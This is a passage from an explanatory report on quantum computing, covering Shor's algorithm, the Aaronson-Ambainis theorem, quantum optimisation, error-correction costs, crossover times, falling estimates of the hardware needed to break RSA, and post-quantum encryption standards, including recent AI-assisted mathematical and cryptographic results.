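If y is 85, each arrow is turned 510/512 of a circle from the one before, so they all point in nearly the same direction and add up. If y is 100, each is turned about 1.17 circles from the one before, so every six or so consecutive arrows are spread around the circle and cancel. Changing the starting point of the series turns all the arrows by the same angle, which does not affect the probabilities. The likely results are therefore close to multiples of 512/6. A classical computer divides the result by 512 and looks for the nearest fraction with a denominator below 21.

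| Likely result | Divided by 512 | Nearest fraction | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 85 | 0.166 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 171 | 0.334 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 256 | 0.500 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 341 | 0.666 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 427 | 0.834 | 5/6 | 6 |

The computer can test each suggestion by checking whether the corresponding power of 2 leaves a remainder of 1. About a third of runs give 6 directly, and a user who gets both 2 and 3 can try their lowest common multiple. Some starting numbers do not lead to factors, but at least half do when the number being factored is a product of two different odd primes.

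With ordinary multiplication, the number of quantum gates needed to factor a number grows roughly as the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The best classical method, the general number field sieve, takes time that grows roughly exponentially with the cube root of the length. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a particular program for a variant of the quantum attack needs 112 measured samples to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number with at least 99 per cent probability, under a mild condition on the primes. Such an attack would need about a million noisy physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*.

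The algorithm works because equal remainders occur at regular intervals, and a quantum computer can use interference to find the interval without reading the whole sequence. Elliptic-curve codes, the main alternative to RSA, contain a similar pattern, so the same approach breaks them.

### How much structure a large speed-up needs

Researchers have long suspected that exponential speed-ups require some such pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this suspicion to a precise conjecture, and Turturean (2026) proved it in November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. According to Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

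The consequence for quantum computers concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits. Suppose a quantum algorithm does this with T queries. Then a classical algorithm can estimate the probability that the quantum algorithm answers "yes" to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of the possible strings, with at most

(4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸

queries. For any fixed ε and δ, this is a power of T, so the quantum advantage in queries is at most polynomial on most inputs. The powers are enormous, though. For ten quantum queries and errors of a tenth, the formula allows 7 × 10³⁴ classical ones, so the theorem leaves plenty of room for large but less than exponential advantages.

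The theorem has to be restricted to most inputs, and because of that restriction it doesn't affect Grover's or Shor's algorithm. A random string of a million bits almost certainly contains a 1, so a classical computer asked whether it does can answer "yes" without reading any bits. Grover's algorithm helps with the extremely rare strings that contain at most a single 1. Shor's algorithm needs a guarantee that its input is periodic, and hardly any random input is.

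The proof uses the fact that after T queries, the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree d at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Turturean proved that if the polynomial has variance v, at least one bit has influence at least (v/d)⁷. A classical algorithm can read the most influential bit, substitute its value, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant.

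To show that an influential bit exists, the proof assigns a weight to every bit at each input. The weights are large enough that changing the polynomial's value by some amount always requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least that amount. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that for a polynomial of degree d, the total weight can be as low as a fixed multiple of d². They then show that with totals this low, the bits cannot all have tiny influence. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another derivation.

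The theorem limits how many times an algorithm must query its input, not how long it takes to process what it reads. It also applies only to yes-or-no questions. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry have constructed a search problem with random data and many acceptable answers that a quantum computer can solve with polynomially many queries, while any classical computer needs exponentially many.

A recent result in cryptography shows that useful structure can go unnoticed for years. Cryptographers are replacing RSA with systems based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because Shor's algorithm does not break them. The new standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For lattices built from a fixed number of components of size n, it takes about n^(c log n)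 steps, where c is a constant. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n but far more slowly than an exponential.

The algorithm is useless against the current standards because they use small values of n, which Ryan (2026) lists as 256, 512 and 1,024 in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Anthropic found no comparable quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure, as we would expect if large speed-ups need structure.

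### Quantum optimisation

The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem leaves open how much quantum computers can help with optimisation, which means finding a good solution among many. Two quantum methods have attracted particular attention.

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), which Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann proposed in 2014, repeatedly alternates two operations on a superposition of all solutions. The first rotates each solution's amplitude by an angle that depends on its score. The second mixes the amplitudes of similar solutions, so that interference can strengthen the good ones. The user adjusts the size of both steps to get the best results. In general, there is no guarantee that a moderate number of rounds beats classical methods. Its inventors soon used QAOA on a problem related to 3-SAT and obtained a better guarantee than any then-known classical algorithm, but other researchers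 later found a classical algorithm with a stronger one.

The evidence for QAOA comes mostly from small experiments and simulations. In 2024, Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues tested it on a problem that arises in radar design, where the goal is to find a sequence of N plus and minus signs that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. In simulations of up to 40 qubits, the time QAOA needed grew as 1.46ᴺ, which is worse than the 1.34ᴺ of the best classical heuristic. Combining QAOA with a form of Grover's search should reduce this to 1.21ᴺ, which is still exponential. Nobody knows whether the trend continues for larger N.

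Decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a stronger theoretical case. In their main example, the task is to find a polynomial that takes an allowed value at as many of a large set of points as possible, where half of the possible values at each point are allowed. If the polynomial has a tenth as many adjustable coefficients as there are points, a classical computer can choose the coefficients to guarantee allowed values at a tenth of the points. About half of the remaining points will also have allowed values by chance, which brings the total to about 55 per cent. The quantum algorithm reaches about 72 per cent. Jordan and colleagues knew of no classical algorithm that could match this in polynomial time.

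The method gives better solutions larger amplitudes. Preparing that superposition directly would be hard, but a quantum Fourier transform turns the task into correcting errors in a coded message. For this problem, the code is a Reed-Solomon code, for which fast decoding methods exist. The advantage thus depends on algebraic structure that many practical problems may lack. Ojas Parekh showed in 2025 that the method offers no advantage for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, because whenever the method has a useful guarantee, a classical computer can solve the problem exactly in polynomial time.

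An AI would face many optimisation problems, such as scheduling or circuit design. So far there is no good reason to expect an exponential quantum speed-up for most of them.

### How secure the classical hardness assumptions are

Every claim of an exponential speed-up in total running time assumes that no fast classical algorithm exists. Nobody has proved this for factoring, or proved that BQP is larger than BPP. Complexity theorists often compare machines that can all consult the same enormous table of random bits, and proving a quantum advantage on typical problems in that setting seemed easier. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem makes this route less promising. Blanc and colleagues point out that such a proof would now imply a closely related separation without the table, which is the kind of proof researchers have been unable to find.

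For now, the evidence that no fast classical algorithms exist is that people have searched for them and failed. Such evidence looked weaker after October 2026, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses that researchers had relied on for decades. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Experts believed that the exponents in their running times, n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, could not be lowered. Anthropic's model Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers both, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams strengthened it to reach exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

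Researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into one about triangles in a network, which is equivalent to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers (matrices). They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves the triangle problem faster by adapting a 1982 matrix multiplication method to skip operations needed only for unwanted entries. Because a faster algorithm for the triangle problem also speeds up the problems that can be converted into it, this one improvement sped up many problems at once.

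The gain is tiny in practice. For a trillion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the work by about 2 per cent, even if the new algorithm adds no overhead.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms take a number of steps equal to 2 to a power that grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough n they need fewer steps than Grover's search with its 2^(n/2) queries. However, the n required is far larger than in any possible input. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that in a favourable case an improved version overtakes the best earlier classical algorithms only at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, whereas the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶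 atoms.

A slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm reduces the exponent for 3-SAT from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. The paper also shows that many conclusions based on the refuted hypothesis still hold with only a small change. Some experts had never trusted the refuted hypothesis, and The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes the computer scientist Ryan Williams as a longtime sceptic who felt vindicated.

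These discoveries should make people somewhat less confident that factoring is hard for classical computers, because experts had also failed for decades to improve the exponents for 3SUM and shortest routes before an AI succeeded. There is also less theoretical reason to think factoring is hard than to think 3-SAT is. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, whereas nobody knows of a comparable consequence of a fast factoring algorithm.

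But the results don't suggest that such an algorithm is close. A 2 per cent saving on a problem that was already polynomial is very different from making a super-polynomial problem polynomial. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't help either. Factoring can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the exponent would then be almost proportional to the length of the number, while the number field sieve already has an exponent close to the cube root of the length. The new techniques rearrange calculations with large tables of numbers and have no obvious connection to prime factors.

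AI systems can also widen the quantum advantage. Anthropic's work on lattices produced a new quantum algorithm but did not improve classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems. Earlier in 2026, however, one of its researchers worked with an AI model on a classical attack against HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature system. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the attack halves the effective key size. Grover's algorithm gives the same reduction for a key search but needs a quantum computer.

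### What AI has done to RSA

False rumours spread in late November 2026 that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in September the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis had used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA number, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) gives this as the largest RSA number publicly factored so far. By the standard formula for the number field sieve's running time, a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, or about a billion years on the same hardware.

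Training a neural network to guess the factors works much worse. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* tested a model with 12 billion parameters on 15,523 numbers of only 68 bits, and the model factored one of them. It learned roughly how large the factors were, but predicted their later digits little better than chance.

Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, had more success with 1,024-bit RSA, a key size that current standards no longer allow. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes two findings. One is an attack on some older systems that add fixed data to a message before signing it, to prevent forgery. An attacker who controls about half of the signed block or more can defeat this protection. The attack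 is 1,600 times more efficient than the best earlier one, and a test took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key.

Researchers from the same two institutions also describe an attack on "textbook" RSA, which adds no protective data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack reduces the work for a 1,024-bit key from 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, and for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰. The attacker must first make the device that holds the key process billions of numbers of the attacker's choosing. Both attacks bypass factoring rather than making it easier, so they provide little evidence about whether a classical computer could match Shor's algorithm.

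DeepMind's other finding does concern factoring. An attacker who wants to break many keys of the same length can share part of the work among them, and the agents found a way to reduce the average computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30. By the sieve formula, shortening each key by 130 bits would save about as much. The computation required still grows faster than any polynomial as keys get longer, unlike with Shor's algorithm.

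## What error correction costs, and when a speed-up pays

The speed-ups described so far are measured in steps, without accounting for how long each step takes. A reliable step takes far longer on a quantum computer than on an ordinary chip, because most of the quantum computer's work goes into finding and correcting errors. A quantum computer is therefore faster only on problems large enough that needing fewer steps makes up for each step being slower.

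### Why qubits lose their state

Heat, vibration and other outside disturbances easily disrupt qubits and destroy interference. Imperfect controls also cause errors. For example, a laser pulse that lasts slightly too long changes the amplitudes slightly too much.

These errors are rare but add up quickly. Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 barium-ion qubits, has an error rate of about 8 in 10,000 for its two-qubit gates, according to *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026). At that rate, a program with 1,000 such gates would run without an error 45 per cent of the time, and a program with 10,000 about once in 3,000 attempts. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates.

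### Finding an error without reading the data

A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't do this, because the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown state, and reading the qubits to compare them would destroy the superposition.

Error-correcting codes avoid both problems by spreading one qubit's state over several entangled qubits. In the simplest code, a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 becomes three qubits with amplitudes 0.6 for 000 and 0.8 for 111. If the second qubit flips by accident, the amplitudes are now for 010 and 101. The computer then checks whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match.

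| Qubit that flipped | First and second | Second and third |
|---|---|---|
| None | Match | Match |
| First | Differ | Match |
| Second | Differ | Differ |
| Third | Match | Differ |

To make the first check, the computer takes a spare qubit set to 0, flips it if the first data qubit is 1, and flips it again if the second is 1. The spare qubit ends at 0 if the two data qubits match and at 1 if they differ. Measuring it helps locate the error but reveals nothing about the amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, because the result is the same for both parts of the superposition.

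Qubits can also have sign errors, which turn 0.8 into −0.8. The three-qubit code does not detect these, so practical codes add a second set of checks that compare signs. The same checks handle small errors, because a slight disturbance leaves a qubit in a superposition of "unchanged" and "flipped", and the check forces it into one or the other.

### The threshold theorem

If each of the three qubits flips with probability p, the code fails when at least two flip, which happens with probability about 3p². For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is three in a million. This calculation assumes perfect checks, but real checks use extra qubits and gates, which cause errors of their own, so a larger code has more places where errors can occur.

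The threshold theorem states that larger codes still win if the physical error rate p is below a certain value, p_th. For the codes that most hardware groups use, the error rate of the logical qubit is roughly proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where d is the code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without any check noticing. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Each increase of d by 2 divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, which researchers call the suppression factor. If p is above the threshold, this factor is below 1 and a larger code makes matters worse.

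Below the threshold, a large gain in accuracy takes relatively few extra qubits. The number of physical qubits grows as d², where d is the code distance, while the error rate falls exponentially with d. With a suppression factor of 10, doubling the distance from 11 to 22 takes about four times as many qubits and makes errors more than 100,000 times rarer.

### Why logical operations are slow

Protecting stored data is easier than computing with it. With many error-correcting codes, a computer can perform some logical gates by applying a simple gate to each physical qubit separately. These are usually Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard gate and the gate that flips one qubit if another is 1. But a classical computer can efficiently simulate any program made only of Clifford gates, so a quantum speed-up needs another kind of gate, such as the Toffoli gate or the single-qubit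 T gate.

The usual way to apply such a gate is to prepare a separate "magic state", which the gate uses up. Part of the machine works as a factory that turns many faulty magic states into a few good ones. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated how long this takes in the surface code, a grid of qubits in which each interacts only with its neighbours. A Toffoli gate takes 5.5 rounds of checks per unit of distance, or about 170 microseconds at distance 30 and one microsecond per round. An ordinary transistor circuit performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond. Counting the hardware each operation occupies as well as the time, Babbush and colleagues put the difference at about a factor of ten billion.

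A newer method called magic state cultivation grows a single good state instead of distilling it from many, which takes much less hardware. However, *The practical cost of magic state cultivation* (2026) points out that existing estimates assume a perfect final measurement to decide which states to keep. That measurement would destroy the state, so a working computer can't use it and needs more resources for every gate.

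A classical program called a decoder must also use the checks to work out which errors occurred, fast enough to keep up with the quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues expect decoding to occupy thousands of processor cores.

### The crossover for a quadratic speed-up

These delays determine when a quadratic speed-up starts to pay. Suppose a quantum computer needs M evaluations of some function, each taking a time t_q, while a classical computer needs M² evaluations, each taking t_c. The total times are M·t_q and M²·t_c. They are equal when M = t_q/t_c, and both computers then take

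t_q²/t_c

If a quantum evaluation takes 10 milliseconds and a classical one takes 10 nanoseconds, a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up catches up with the classical one after a million quantum evaluations. That takes 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, and the classical computer is faster for any shorter job. The 10-millisecond figure is generous to the quantum computer, since it leaves time for only about 60 Toffoli gates in a row.

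Most problems with a quadratic quantum speed-up are easy to divide among many classical processors. A million processors cut the classical time by a factor of a million. The quantum computer must then run a million times as many evaluations before it overtakes them, which raises the crossover time to 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 300 years.

Larger speed-ups change the result dramatically. If the classical computer needs M³ or M⁴ evaluations, the same reasoning gives the following crossover times.

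| Speed-up | Against one processor | Against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (M² becomes M) | 2.8 hours | 317 years |
| Cubic (M³ becomes M) | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Quartic (M⁴ becomes M) | 1 second | 100 seconds |

The search through a trillion plans in the previous section is close to the crossover for one classical processor. Grover's algorithm needs 785,000 rounds, which take 2.2 hours at 10 milliseconds each. One classical processor takes 1.4 hours on average, and a million of them take 5 milliseconds.

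The 300-year figure compares a million processors with a single quantum computer. A million quantum computers could each search a share of the candidates and together finish a thousand times faster than one. The crossover time would then return to t_q²/t_c, or three hours. Quadratic speed-ups could therefore be worthwhile if error-corrected quantum computers ever became about as cheap as ordinary processors, but nothing in current designs suggests that they will.

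### Two well-known estimates and their revisions

Babbush and colleagues at Google used slightly different times, 17 milliseconds and 33 nanoseconds, and found a crossover of 2.4 hours against one processor and 280 years against a million. They also worked out a more realistic case, a 512-variable optimisation problem for which other researchers had already designed a detailed quantum program. Its crossover was 320 days against one processor and 880,000 years against a million. If that problem allowed a quartic speed-up, which they don't expect, the crossover against a million processors would fall to about five hours.

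Because t_q is squared, making quantum hardware ten times faster cuts the crossover time a hundredfold. Babbush and colleagues calculate that, against a thousand processors, Toffoli gates a hundred times faster would still leave a crossover time of 32 days for the optimisation problem. Gates a thousand times faster would reduce it to 7.7 hours, but they think this would probably require a breakthrough.

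In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated how complicated the function could be if a quantum computer had to beat a classical one within about two weeks. They assumed a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, each able to perform a gate every 10 microseconds, and compared it with a single classical chip. With a quadratic speed-up, each evaluation could contain at most 68 operations on single bits, or a fifth of one multiplication of 16-bit numbers. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 such multiplications, and a quartic one 2.8 million. They conclude that quadratic speed-ups are not enough, and both groups recommend looking for larger ones.

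Hoefler and colleagues assume that the classical chip can work on many parts of the function at once. They acknowledge that functions whose steps must run strictly one after another would suit the quantum computer much better, but regard such functions as unrealistic.

Later work supports the rule for Grover-style search. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites two further studies with the same conclusion, one on search and one on attacks against lattices. It also finds that classical machines remain faster and cheaper for computing the hashes Bitcoin miners need. The more optimistic papers mostly rely on better-than-quadratic speed-ups.

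*Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025) studies 8-SAT, a relative of 3-SAT with eight variables in each condition. It combines QAOA, the optimisation method described earlier, with a form of Grover's search. For random problems near the point where solutions become rare, the combination should overtake the best classical program at 179 variables, after 15 hours on 74 million physical qubits. The classical program was limited to 46 processor cores so that it would use no more energy than the quantum computer's decoder. The paper estimates that, with better hardware and error correction, the crossover against a supercomputer with 725,760 cores would come at about three hours. By the paper's formulas the speed-up is roughly quartic, which fits the earlier rule. The result depends on a trend in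 QAOA's performance continuing to 623 rounds.

Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, consider random sampling from the low-energy states of a network of interacting magnets. Classical programs do this by proposing random changes and accepting or rejecting each one. Earlier quantum versions sped up this process quadratically, with a crossover that Incudini and Mazzola put at about 1,000 years. Their own version also uses a quantum process to choose the changes, which raises the speed-up to about the sixth power and reduces the crossover to less than a day. Their estimate of how the work grows with network size comes from simulations of only 3 to 10 magnets, so it could easily fail for large networks.

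*Regularized Warm-Started Quantum Approximate Optimization and Conditions for Surpassing Classical Solvers* (2026) estimates an even shorter crossover time. For Max-Cut on 3,000 points, it estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than 1.3 million physical qubits would overtake classical solvers in under 0.2 seconds. The estimate compares how quickly each reaches a solution of a given quality, and no theorem guarantees the advantage. An AI company could reasonably hope for such gains on particular optimisation problems, but it could not count on them.

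### Helios and Willow

The best error correction to date comes from Helios. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit in codes of three sizes. In each trial they prepared a known state, ran 20 cycles of checks, and read the result. At distance 7, three of 29,000 trials gave the wrong answer, or about five errors per million cycles. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few failures, and their 68 per cent confidence range is three to nine per million.

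They also measured the error rate of random two-qubit Clifford operations on logical qubits.

| Code | Physical qubits per logical qubit, including those for checks | Memory error per cycle | Error per two-qubit logical operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Not reported | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Distance 3 | 13 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Distance 5 | 37 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Distance 7 | 73 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not tested |

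Memory errors became about twelve times rarer with each step in distance, and errors in operations about nine times rarer. Much of the improvement came from laser pulses that return atoms to the two states used as 0 and 1 after they have drifted into others. At distance 5, the pulses made memory errors eight times rarer. Two distance-7 logical qubits would have needed more physical qubits than Helios has.

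The experiment included no T gates, which a useful computation needs. Decoding also happened after the run, but T gates would require it during the run. Lavasani and colleagues tested neural-network decoders on the recorded data and found them about ten times faster than necessary.

Other tests on the same machine gave less impressive results. Berthusen, Lavasani and Benhemou (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, used a more compact code and measured 46 memory errors per million cycles and 280 errors per million two-qubit logical operations. *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) describes running complete small algorithms on Helios and its predecessor. The encoded versions performed almost as well as the unencoded ones. Two cycles of correction improved the results, but four could introduce more errors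 than they removed.

In The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the memory result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations. Quantinuum projects in the same article that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. If errors keep falling twelvefold per step, that rate requires a code distance of about 19 to 21, or roughly 300 data qubits for each logical qubit. The projection therefore seems to leave out the qubits used for error checks, which would almost double the total unless the machine reused them.

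Google's Willow chip has 105 superconducting qubits. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives its error rate in comparable memory tests as 772 per million cycles, about 150 times that of Helios. In Google's 2024 results, each step up in code distance roughly halved Willow's error rate. Like the five-per-million figure for Helios, these error rates measure how well the machine stores a qubit rather than how well it computes.

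But Willow is much faster. It completes a cycle of checks in about a microsecond, while Helios takes several milliseconds, judging by the decoder speeds that Lavasani and colleagues report. Such slowness is a severe handicap for quadratic speed-ups. Babbush and colleagues expected a Toffoli gate to take about 17 milliseconds on trapped atoms like those in Helios, a hundred times longer than on superconducting qubits. This lengthens the crossover time ten-thousandfold, from 2.4 hours to almost three years in their most favourable case.

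### IBM's sampling experiment

Other experiments try to show that a quantum computer can already do something classical computers can't. Usually the machine runs a random program and produces samples of its output, a task that has no practical use but seems hard to imitate. Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) report in *Helios* that their machine does this well beyond the reach of classical simulation. It is hard to confirm that the samples are right when no classical computer can reproduce them.

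On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that they had overcome this difficulty in a computation "beyond the practical reach of classical computers" (IBM, 2026). The computation used 70 logical qubits in a line and took about 15 minutes. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan reproduced it on classical hardware in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026). They calculated the exact probability of every published output in 37 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. They could not have stored all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes of the 70 qubits, so they worked along the line, taking in the whole history of one qubit before moving to the next. This kept their largest table to 2³⁵ entries. The 468 T gates that were supposed to make the simulation hard did not affect the computing resources it needed.

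IBM and its partners then joined the ends of the line to form a ring, which defeats this method. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experiment, which encoded 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones. Manabe, Gu and Pan are now among the authors. To test the machine, the team first ran a program made only of Clifford gates, whose correct output a classical computer can work out. They measured a fidelity of 0.38, where 1 means the machine's state is exactly as intended. They then added 314 T gates where they would not disturb the checks. On IBM's hardware a T gate is a change in the timing of later pulses and adds almost no noise, so the team could infer that the hard program's fidelity was at least 0.349.

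The team knows of no classical method that could simulate the new version in a practical time, but doesn't rule one out. The experiment also detects errors without correcting them. The computer discards every run that fails a check, which left about 4 runs in 10,000. Longer programs would leave even fewer, so the approach can't scale to the computations that matter for science or code-breaking.

Those computations are also far longer. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that recent sampling experiments used a few thousand operations, that early practical uses will need a million to a billion, and that broad use in chemistry, cryptography and optimisation would need a billion to a trillion.

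### The falling cost of breaking RSA

Code-breaking shows how quickly estimates of the necessary hardware can change. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), researchers in 2010 thought that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cut the estimate to 20 million, mainly through more efficient arithmetic. In 2025 Gidney reduced it to under a million.

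Several papers in 2026 went further by replacing the surface code with low-density parity-check codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits would be enough for a month-long attack. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimates that an attack would need 22,593 qubits and take a little over three days. Cat qubits are superconducting devices that rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the code can mainly target sign errors.

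Reducing the number of qubits often makes the attack slower. Multiplying the two figures shows how much of each reduction is a real saving.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney (2025) | 1 million | 5 days | 120 million |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, smallest machine | 100,000 | 1 month | 72 million |
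| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, larger machine | 1 million | 8 hours | 8 million |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |

Between 2019 and 2025, most of the reduction in qubits came from accepting a longer attack. The savings in 2026 are larger, but they depend on hardware that is harder to build. Low-density codes need links between distant qubits, which flat superconducting chips do not normally provide. Neutral atoms can move next to each other instead, but they are slow, and according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, decoding these codes can take 30 to 100 milliseconds.

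The lowest figure comes from Oratomic, a company that develops neutral-atom computers. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that 26,000 qubits could break a common 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a few days, and that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take ten to a hundred times as long. The paper notes that the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits.

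The main obstacle is now keeping tens of thousands of low-error qubits working together for days, which no machine has yet done. Physical error rates are a smaller problem, since *The Pinnacle Architecture* assumes one error per thousand operations and Helios's two-qubit gates already do slightly better. Lower qubit estimates do little to make quadratic speed-ups worthwhile, because that depends on how fast each logical operation runs, and codes that save qubits often make those operations slower.

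### How new encryption standards respond

The practical defence is to stop using RSA and elliptic-curve codes before such a machine exists. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards designed to resist quantum attacks, and all three run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rely on the lattice problems described earlier. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, relies only on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. It would therefore remain secure even if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems.

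Protecting encrypted messages is more urgent than replacing signatures, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available. A draft NIST plan from November 2024 would discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbid RSA entirely after 2035. The falling estimates are a reason to replace RSA sooner.

Ciphers in which both sides share a secret key, such as AES, do not need replacing. Shor's algorithm doesn't apply to them, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁶⁴ evaluations, one after another, to find a 128-bit key. At 10 milliseconds each, that would take a quantum computer nearly six billion years.

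## What a quantum computer would do for science by simulating nature

Feynman wanted a quantum computer for science, although its best-known use is code-breaking. An AI that could simulate molecules and materials accurately could predict their behaviour where it would otherwise have to guess or run an experiment. How much a quantum computer would help depends on how many of these cases digital computers can't handle, and classical methods have recently handled several that researchers had expected to need a quantum computer.

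### Turning a molecule into qubits

Feynman's point about the exponential number of amplitudes applies to chemistry. Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, each of which can hold one electron with spin up and one with spin down. A standard model of a small cluster with two iron atoms has 30 electrons in 20 orbitals. There are about 240 million ways to arrange them, so a classical computer can store an amplitude for each arrangement and solve the equations exactly. A standard model of a cluster with eight metal atoms has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which gives about 4 × 10³⁵ arrangements, too many for any digital memory to store an amplitude for each.

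A quantum computer can hold the same state in 152 qubits, one for each of the two places in every orbital. A qubit is 1 if an electron occupies its place and 0 if the place is empty, so each arrangement of electrons corresponds to one string of bits.

Two-state elements can imitate electrons, though Feynman was unsure of this because exchanging two electrons reverses the sign of the amplitude. When an electron moves from one orbital to another, the program reverses the sign if the number of occupied orbitals in between is odd.

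### Simulating time in short steps

Seth Lloyd, whose limits on computing speed came up earlier, proved in 1996 that a quantum computer can efficiently imitate any system whose parts interact in small groups. Suppose the system is a magnet, with one qubit for each atom. An outside field rotates every atom while neighbouring atoms also influence each other. The computer can reproduce either effect with simple gates, but it has no gate for both at once. It therefore alternates between them in short steps:

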